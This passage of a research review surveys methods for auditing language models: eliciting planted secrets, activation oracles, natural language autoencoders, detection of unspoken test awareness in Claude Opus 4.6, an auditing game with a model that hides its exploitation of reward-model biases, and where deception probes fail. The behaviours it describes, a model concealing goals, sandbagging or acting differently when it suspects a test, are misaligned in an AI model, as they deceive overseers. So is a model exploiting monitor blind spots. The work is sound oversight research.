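A better test needs secrets that are harder to infer from ordinary answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, October 2025) presented such a test with three types of model.

New Taboo models had the secret words "gold", "moon" and "flag". A side-constraint model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, received an extra instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. In one training example, a user asks when smartphones were first made, and the encoded instruction is to deliver the message as a telegram. The model answers with a telegram but has learned never to reveal the instruction.

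The user-gender models, again based on Gemma 2 9B, gave advice suited to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender. In one pair of training examples about iron intake, the answer for the "female" model recommends 18 mg a day and the answer for the "male" model recommends 8 mg. Neither model's training data stated the user's gender directly. The researchers confirmed in a separate multiple-choice test that the models used the user's gender.

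An auditor, itself a small language model, had to guess each secret. It knew what kind of secret to look for and always saw one prompt and one response. In addition, it received the output of one elicitation method. The white-box methods included the logit lens and a variant that compares an activation with the model's input vector for each token, so that it finds words related to the current token and not only likely next words. With SAEs, the auditor saw either written descriptions of the most informative features or the tokens closest to their directions. The researchers ranked features by

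score = (average activation) × log(1/d)

where d is how often the feature is active in general text. For equal activation, a feature active on one token in 1,000 scores three times as high as one active on one token in ten. This favours specific features over those that are nearly always on.

The table compares ordinary prompts with direct prompts, which try to make the model reveal its secret. For Taboo and gender, the figures are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would give 50 for gender. For the side constraint, GPT-4 rated from 0 to 100 how close the best of five guesses came to the real instruction. The researchers tested the black-box methods only with direct prompts.

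| Information for the auditor | Taboo, ordinary | Taboo, direct | Constraint, ordinary | Constraint, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Token similarity | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| SAE, tokens | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
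| SAE, descriptions | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| Random noise in activations | – | 1.4 | – | 16.8 | – | 57.1 |
| Prefilled answer (black-box) | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
| Model writes the user's turn (black-box) | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

With direct prompts, black-box methods scored highest on all three secrets, though no method worked well on Taboo. The most successful one had the model write the user's next message. The idea came from earlier work, which suggested that a model may learn secrecy only for its role as the assistant. On gender, SAE descriptions came within about 11 points of this method. On the side constraint, the best white-box score was just over half as high. Two other black-box methods, more random sampling and a long prompt full of examples of disclosure, gained less than 10 points over the response alone.

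White-box methods did best on the Taboo models' ordinary hints, where three of them doubled the auditor's success rate. As a control, the researchers extracted the same information from the untuned base model. The success rate with the logit lens then fell to 19.4%, below the 42.1% without it. The useful signal therefore came from the secret-keeping model, not from the prompt or the tool.

The same white-box methods failed on Taboo with direct prompts. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to reveal a word without representing it internally. Activation-based methods can recover only what the model is representing at that moment, so they work better when the auditor gives the model a task that requires the secret. The side-constraint model's prompt contained its encoded instruction, so the researchers could read activations there even if the model refused to discuss the instruction.

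An auditor would also have trouble choosing a white-box tool in advance. SAE descriptions were the best such tool for gender, but on the side constraint they did worse than the response alone with ordinary prompts. The small auditors handled long lists badly, so the researchers had to process up to 200 tokens or descriptions in stages.

Black-box methods are also sensitive to wording. In a validation test on the gender models, ten wordings of the prefilled answer succeeded between 45% and 88% of the time, and the researchers chose the best. They also chose layers and token positions partly by experiment. Someone looking for an unknown secret could not test these choices against the right answer.

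The researchers also found that training data can make white-box methods look better than they are. In an earlier draft, they trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made white-box methods unrealistically effective on Taboo. In the final version, the training data contains ten times as much unrelated chat as material about the secret. The May paper describes only game conversations in its training data, so the same bias may have inflated its white-box results.

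These secrets all come from a single round of fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets learned through longer, more complicated training might be spread more widely through the activations and be harder to extract. The black-box methods worked here because the concealment was easy to get around, so they might also be less effective on models trained more robustly to keep secrets.

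### What counts as latent knowledge?

In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) claim more general success. Their method reportedly identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. They tested it on Llama-3 and Mistral models, using questions about common misconceptions, a quirky-model dataset and 400 scenarios about deceptive behaviour.

MechELK has three stages. It first patches in activations from a prompt that contains the correct answer, to find the layer with the largest effect. In that layer it looks for SAE features that are more active with the correct answer than with wrong ones. It then nudges the activation slightly along each feature's direction v, both ways, and measures

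score = [P(correct | x + εv) − P(correct | x − εv)] / 2ε

where x is the activation and ε the size of the nudge. A feature passes if its score is above a threshold. Finally, MechELK adds up the directions that passed, weighted by their scores, and steers the model with the result. If the model now answers correctly, the method has "elicited" the knowledge.

Every stage before the final steering uses the correct answer, so an auditor can run the method as described only if they already know what they are trying to elicit. Steering towards a known answer also does not show that the answer was already stored in the model, because almost any model has directions that make a given answer more likely, whether it is right or wrong. One control would be to run all three stages with a wrong answer as the target. If the method elicited wrong answers about as often, the 78.3% would measure how easily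 the model can be steered.

The definition behind the figure is also too loose. Park and colleagues count a fact as latent knowledge if the model answers wrongly but some linear function of the activations scores the correct answer above the others. For a single question, such a function nearly always exists. Suppose the activation is (1, 3) with answer A and (2, 1) with answer B. The first coordinate ranks B higher and the second ranks A higher, so the model would seem to know both. The same holds for four answers in a space of thousands of dimensions. Mallen and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring one probe to work on many questions it was not trained on.

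Some of the paper's averages also do not match its own results. It reports an average accuracy of 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for CCS, but the six results in its main table average 83.4% and 74.0%. The reported averages give MechELK a smaller lead over CCS than the table does, but the mismatch still makes the paper's other figures harder to trust. The 78.3% figure is best treated as an unconfirmed claim about steering with known answers.

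### Secrets that researchers did not plant

Researchers train model organisms to hold a secret for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead uses Qwen3 models, which have correct information about politically censored topics but learned to conceal it during their developer's training. The researchers can check the elicited answers against other sources.

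The methods that recovered the most correct facts were again ones that don't read activations: prefilled answers, prompts with a few example answers, and fine-tuning for honesty. The best of these also worked on larger open-weight models. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, but nobody has to find or interpret a direction. The paper's result suggests that the artificial secrets in the October benchmark were not the only reason prefilling worked there. However, the developer may have trained the models to avoid certain topics without trying to make them resist an auditor, which would leave the information relatively easy to extract.

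Activation probes did better at the narrower task of detecting when a censored model was lying. They performed about as well as a language model asked to classify the answers, which was already close to the upper bound, and they needed less compute. For these secrets, black-box methods and fine-tuning were better than internal methods at recovering the true answers.

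## Can activations be translated into reliable plain language?

The logit lens and SAEs produce lists of words or features that an auditor still has to interpret. A probe detects only what it was built to detect. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences, so an auditor can ask what a model's goal is. Auditors can read the answers easily but have much more trouble telling which ones are true.

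### LatentQA

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a copy of Llama-3-8B, called the decoder, to answer questions about the original model's activations. Each training example combined an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", with an ordinary message, such as "What color is the sky?" Another language model wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, for example "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The researchers recorded the original model's activations at layer 15, fed them into the decoder as if they were part of its input, and trained it to give the written answer to each question.

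A decoder could do well by picking the word "pirate" out of the activations for the instruction, so in part of the data the researchers supplied only the activations for the message about the sky, where traces of the instruction were fainter. The full dataset had 16,732 items about goals, personas and facts given in the prompt.

In one test, the decoder received activations from a phrase about a subject and had to answer a question about that subject, such as which sport LeBron James plays. Its accuracy averaged 70% over six kinds of fact. Linear probes trained separately for each kind averaged 38%, and Patchscopes, an earlier method that feeds activations into a copy of the model without further training, averaged 32%. But the decoder is itself a language model, so if it recovers the name from the activations, it can supply the sport from facts it learned in training, which a linear probe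 cannot do.

Another test is harder to explain this way. Llama role-played a famous person, and the decoder received only the activations for the user's message. GPT-4 was given the whole conversation, but the decoder identified the persona more often than GPT-4 did, by 18.7 percentage points when all 25 candidates were scientists and by 2.7 points with a more varied list. In one conversation the reply mentioned a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and the decoder correctly named Shannon's work on information theory. Pan and colleagues warned that training might also teach a decoder to hallucinate, because there is no independent record of what an activation contains.

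### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) expanded the training data to about a million examples. They kept the LatentQA conversations and added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In about 600,000 examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. This task needs no labels, so more examples can be made from any text.

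An oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), for example, the oracle's activation changes by (6, 8).

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four models and applied them, without further training, to fine-tuned versions of those models. On the secret-keeping models built by Cywiński and colleagues, an oracle identified the Taboo word 21% of the time when the word was requested directly in the prompt, while the best earlier white-box method managed 4%. On the hidden side constraint, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method. Oracles also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of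 secret. The oracle needed only one question, which made it much simpler to use than the earlier pipelines, although the researchers had used validation examples to choose the better of two wordings.

A cleaner test used models fine-tuned on invented biographies of 100 fictional people. The prompt was only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to state that person's favourite food, sport or drink. The answer was in neither the prompt nor the oracle's own knowledge. Accuracy was about 14% for the open-weight models, where an untrained copy scored 5%, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the fine-tuned open-weight models answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time. The oracles therefore recovered some facts that existed only in the weights, but missed most of them. Some of the missed facts may not have been in the activations, since processing a name does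 not require retrieving the person's favourite food.

### Guesses from nearby text

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, March 2026) reported tests of the released Qwen3 oracles on safety-related tasks. An automated judge classified 49% of 77 answers about the model's reasoning as vague or generic. More specific answers were often wrong. In one case, an oracle mentioned the letters in "BANANA" while the model was working on a problem about arranging plates.

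Even a correct answer from an oracle may reveal little about the model's internal state. Most of an oracle's training rewards it for reconstructing nearby text, so it can recover a few words of the prompt and guess the rest, as any reader could. The researchers call this text inversion. To rule it out, they tested the oracle on identical text that a model had written in different internal states. They gave Qwen3-32B geometry problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary measurement, and collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both versions. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified the missing information.

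An oracle can also appear to read activations when it is drawing on its own knowledge. When asked what Qwen3 was hiding about politically censored topics, an oracle gave relevant facts, but an oracle that received no activations gave them at least as readily. Oracle training had apparently weakened the censorship inherited from Qwen3.

Some results suggested that the oracles were reading activations. The researchers asked them why a reasoning model was about to change course, at points where the preceding text did not make this obvious. About 5% of roughly 2,300 answers were correct, specific and impossible for another language model to guess from that text. An oracle also detected when the researchers steered a model towards talking like a pirate, even when the steering was so weak that another model detected no change in the text.

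### What better training fixed

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Nanda and Karvonen, tried to fix these faults. They suspected that the LatentQA questions encouraged guessing, because the activations often did not contain the answers. For their new dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The team also used activations from five neighbouring layers, trained on text the target model had written, and added the activations at greater strength.

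These changes raised the average score on the team's own benchmark, where zero is chance, from 0.24 to 0.44. The new data alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Answers became less vague, but specificity rose from 0.08 to only 0.21 on the same kind of scale. Invented details also became less common as the team strengthened the injected activations. The researchers still call the improvement in capability marginal and say that oracles continue to hallucinate frequently.

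They also argue that some of the failures reported in March came from how the answers were scored. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which makes them look useless even if their probability of "Yes" rises in the right cases. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle was 50% accurate but had an AUC of 0.83. However, scoring cannot explain the whole disagreement. Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, and theirs was 0.60 on a sycophancy test with only 20 prompts. Scoring also doesn't explain the result on the 54 neutral phrases, unless the probabilities differed where the answers were the same.

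*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a single answer from an oracle is a plain sentence with no sign of certainty. For open questions, it recommends asking several times. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 47% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers and reported a word only if at least eight agreed, 94% of the reported words were right, but the oracle gave a usable answer in only 19% of cases. Out of 100 cases, an auditor would get about 18 correct words and one wrong one, instead of 47 correct and 53 wrong, which is better for someone who can't check the answers.

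### Blind spots in fine-tuned readers

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that, surprisingly, an oracle trained on the model under investigation reads that model less well than an oracle trained on a different model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, then trained an oracle on each copy's activations. They used the standard oracle training data, which contains no questions about the secret word.

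Some of the copies had learned to give helpful hints from game conversations alone. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word in these copies 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for an oracle trained on a copy with a different secret, and only 35% for one trained on a copy with the same secret. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was particularly bad at finding "leaf". It tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon" even in a model trained with both secrets. Every oracle did worse on copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

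A linear probe on the oracle's late activations could still identify the secret word well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the word partly recovered, so those layers seem to block it from reaching the output. A plausible reason is that the word left a trace in nearly all the training activations but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it as background.

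The obvious precaution is to train the activation reader on an earlier, clean version of the model, but *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a version may not exist because some unwanted behaviours emerge during pre-training. In its tests on two models with planted quirks, oracles trained from those models rarely identified the quirk.

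### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

All these oracles were trained on questions with known answers, which limits training to what researchers already know how to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need such questions. It uses two models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which resembles an SAE but uses a paragraph of English in place of the list of features.

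Training starts with supervised examples, because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense when given an activation. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and summarises what a language model would need to track at each cut-off. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

Reinforcement learning then replaces the summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions z of the same activation h, the reconstructor turns each into an estimate ĥ(z), and each description earns the reward

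reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting style. The reconstructor also learns from the new descriptions. Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8) comes from a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty. If "Korean court history" leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If "a cooking recipe" leads it to (1, 0), the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the first description.

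Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure quality by how much of the variation among activations the reconstructions capture. The initial summaries captured 30–40%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

NLA descriptions helped researchers find at least one problem in a model's training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model began writing in it. This prompted the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

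The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model uses. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the other completions were odd. So the description had at least partly captured a plan for the rhyme.

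### Why a good reconstruction can contain false claims

In the Joseon example, suppose the verbalizer falsely adds that the passage names a particular king. If the reconstructor still produces (0.8, 0.6), the reward is still −0.08, so training does not penalize the error. The false name may even improve the reconstruction by pointing the reconstructor towards Korean history. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports supporting evidence from a similar method, whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

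Invented details are very common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. They used a language model as a judge to split each description into claims and check them against the source text. In another test, the judge had to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates using only the description. The table gives percentages.

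| Target model | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The descriptions were highly informative but mostly unsupported. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The check would count even a true statement about the model's plans as unsupported if the source text did not mention them.

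Researchers disagree about whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Claude's NLAs. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open-weight models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA with a false alternative and rebuilt the activation. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. The test misses many real dependencies, so 2% is a lower bound, but the reconstructions evidently rely mostly on the gist.

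A worse possibility is that the two models develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can use. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial datasets. A reconstructor trained separately could not use them. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a code in Claude's NLAs, because paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly.

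They recommend reading descriptions for their themes, which are more often accurate than names or quotations. They also give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, since these are more likely to be true. Both rules are based on claims about the input text, which a person can check. It is unclear how well the rules work for claims about what a model believes or intends.

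Lek and colleagues changed the training signal instead. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. This can reward information that the usual method does not. For example, suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description is only "horizontal". The ordinary reconstructor's best guess is the average of the possible activations, which is zero with or without the description. A reconstructor that also has a noisy copy can use the description to rule out a vertical candidate that would otherwise seem plausible. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but its reward still does not measure whether a claim is true.

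Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that a linear probe can always read certain content, and then to check the verbalizer's claims against the probe. In a model with 160 million parameters, the probe scored true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. The method works only for content that developers select in advance, and it requires them to change how they train the model.

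### Unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers can look for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" in its reasoning, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used NLAs to look for such cases in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

For each conversation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description for each. They used a language model to judge whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation, and counted the conversation as showing awareness if at least one description did. The language model's judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples.

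By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

The 5% threshold comes from a control group of 50 real coding conversations. The method flagged two of them (4%), both about designing evaluations. With so few conversations, the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 14%, so a rate only slightly above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence. The method also counts a conversation as aware if any one of its descriptions qualifies, which makes small errors matter more. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of conversations would count as aware. These problems are less likely to explain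 the rates of 16 and 26%.

Further experiments support the measure's validity. When the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from a representation of being tested, measured awareness rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were within the noise.

These experiments do not show how strongly the model suspected a test, and the measure can also miss suspicions. In an evaluation where the model has a chance to blackmail someone, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Applying the NLA to every token would take a lot of compute, since it generates about 500 tokens for each activation.

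Recognising a benchmark is also different from suspecting a trap. Some of the flagged descriptions for SWE-bench identified the text only as consistent with that benchmark's format. The verbalizer, a version of Claude, might recognise the format from the content of the activation even if the target model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than with a model that reads the whole conversation, because the verbalizer sees only one activation. They acknowledge, however, that it could infer more than the activation contains.

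### An auditing game

The researchers tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive they already knew. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it did.

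An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. The agent won only if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases; finding individual oddities, such as the chocolate, was not enough. The researchers trained the agent's NLA and SAE on general text that did not include the invented study.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the model's training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

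NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not those that could search only the pre-training documents, because a simple search of those documents often found the invented study almost immediately. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases without connecting them to reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which an earlier version had undervalued. The change may be fair, but it favours agents with tools for examining those internals.

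The NLA started as a copy of the deceptive model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the invented study. When a description named the study, that information could have come partly from the NLA's weights and not only from the activation. The source doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to discover the motive, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at a particular token.

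Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original version may help isolate what fine-tuning added. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of Taboo models and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, and training the NLA further on such differences improved the results for models it had not seen. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged NLAs to twelve Taboo models without subtraction and still found the secret word in the descriptions of 14 to 27% of tokens. An auditor who read many of those descriptions would see the word repeatedly, along with many false claims.

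## When do probes and steering survive a change of conditions?

Researchers compute a probe or steering vector from particular texts in a particular model, but developers want to use it on whatever people type, often in a later version of the model. Several methods have done worse after such a change. Some code probes lost about ten points on unfamiliar kinds of flaw, the English refusal direction fitted some other languages poorly, and language models trained to describe activations developed blind spots. Studies of other behaviours help explain these failures.

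### Different data

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They generated the training data with GPT-4o. Direct requests produced examples that relied on a few telltale words, so the researchers had the model generate situations first and then write messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

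McKenzie and colleagues tested probes that detect high-stakes conversations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. On six datasets the probes were not trained on, which included medical records, chatbot conversations and requests to software tools, the best probes had a mean AUC above 0.91. But at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of other cases, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones. If 1 conversation in 100 were high-stakes, 10,000 conversations would produce 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using such a probe as a first filter, followed by a check that uses more compute.

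Single words could still mislead the probe. It flagged a message from someone who had gone through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved performance. The synthetic examples remained useful even when the researchers had 256 real ones. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so some of the transfer may reflect how GPT-4o labels high stakes, although people who checked a subset of the labels largely agreed with them.

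Deception probes have a less even record. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a probe for strategic deception, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) later re-examined it. The probe's training data place each factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the …", after two different prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which prompt came before the statement. The training data omit the last five tokens, so the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

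This probe had an AUC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in an evaluation). But it raised false alarms on honest answers, and such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested the resulting probe on ten deception datasets, where its AUC averaged 0.689. The AUC was 0.984 on a dataset of straightforward lies the model had been told to tell, but only 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it knows. An AUC below 0.5 means that honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. In one case, the model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe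 may treat honesty as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

The activations did contain the necessary information, since for nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on the rest. The difficulty was finding a training contrast that suited all of the datasets. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts.

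The probe with the best average on validation data raised the mean AUC only to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, raised it to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because the researchers picked each probe after seeing its test results. When they picked the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, against about 6% expected by chance. They advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it.

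A probe can also score almost perfectly by detecting the wrong thing. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, gave Gemma 3 models factual questions with instructions either to be honest or to lie. Probes distinguished the two conditions with an AUC of at least 0.998. But in 29 to 41% of the cases where the model was told to lie, it seems to have answered correctly anyway, and the probes flagged those cases just as reliably. They had detected the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to obey it. In the largest model, the same probe had an AUC of only 0.147 on examples from MASK and 0.460 on lies told in role-play.

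Two datasets may share a direction even if probes transfer poorly between them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But all the probes did little better than chance (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also notes that lie detectors often fail on a new type of lie, particularly if a reader could not infer the lie from the transcript.

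When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it did well on every kind of statement, including sycophantic lies. This means a general direction existed, but training on one kind of statement had not isolated it. Because the combined probe was trained on examples of each kind, its success does not show that it would work on a new one.

The same researchers found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly. For two probe directions a and b, it is

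similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each direction. Suppose a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is zero. If the test activations have a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two, the new measure is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The probes disagree only about a coordinate that hardly varies, so they rank most examples similarly.

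This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Computing it also requires a probe trained on the new data, so developers can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one before they have labels.

### Longer inputs and unfamiliar styles

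Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) faced these problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and multi-turn conversations. Some test prompts were far longer, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, most of them ordinary code.

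The standard linear probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 3 each, ordinary tokens score −1, and the threshold is zero. If the prompt also contains 50 ordinary tokens, the average is (150 − 50)/100 = 1, so the probe flags it. With 900,000 ordinary tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the request.

Taking the highest token score instead would catch it, but then a single misfire among 900,000 tokens can cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried an intermediate design, which averages over short windows and takes the highest result:

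score = max over t of (Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the score of token j, aⱼ is a learned weight, and both sums cover the ten tokens ending at position t. The probe they selected has ten such components, called heads. They also searched through about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best.

The table shows error rates in percent. The last two columns give false alarms on long coding prompts and on harmless conversations about security.

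| Probe design | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, several turns | False alarms, long | False alarms, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Attention, highest token scores | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 44.0 | 70.5 |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
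| AlphaEvolve | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 1.7 | 6.6 |

Changing how the probe combines its tokens largely solved the problem with long prompts. Training on long prompts also solved it, but made training 22 times as expensive. The window design still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations.

These rates depend on the threshold, which the researchers chose using separate data that contained no long prompts. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The error bars are wide, and the researchers found no significant difference between the window designs and AlphaEvolve's.

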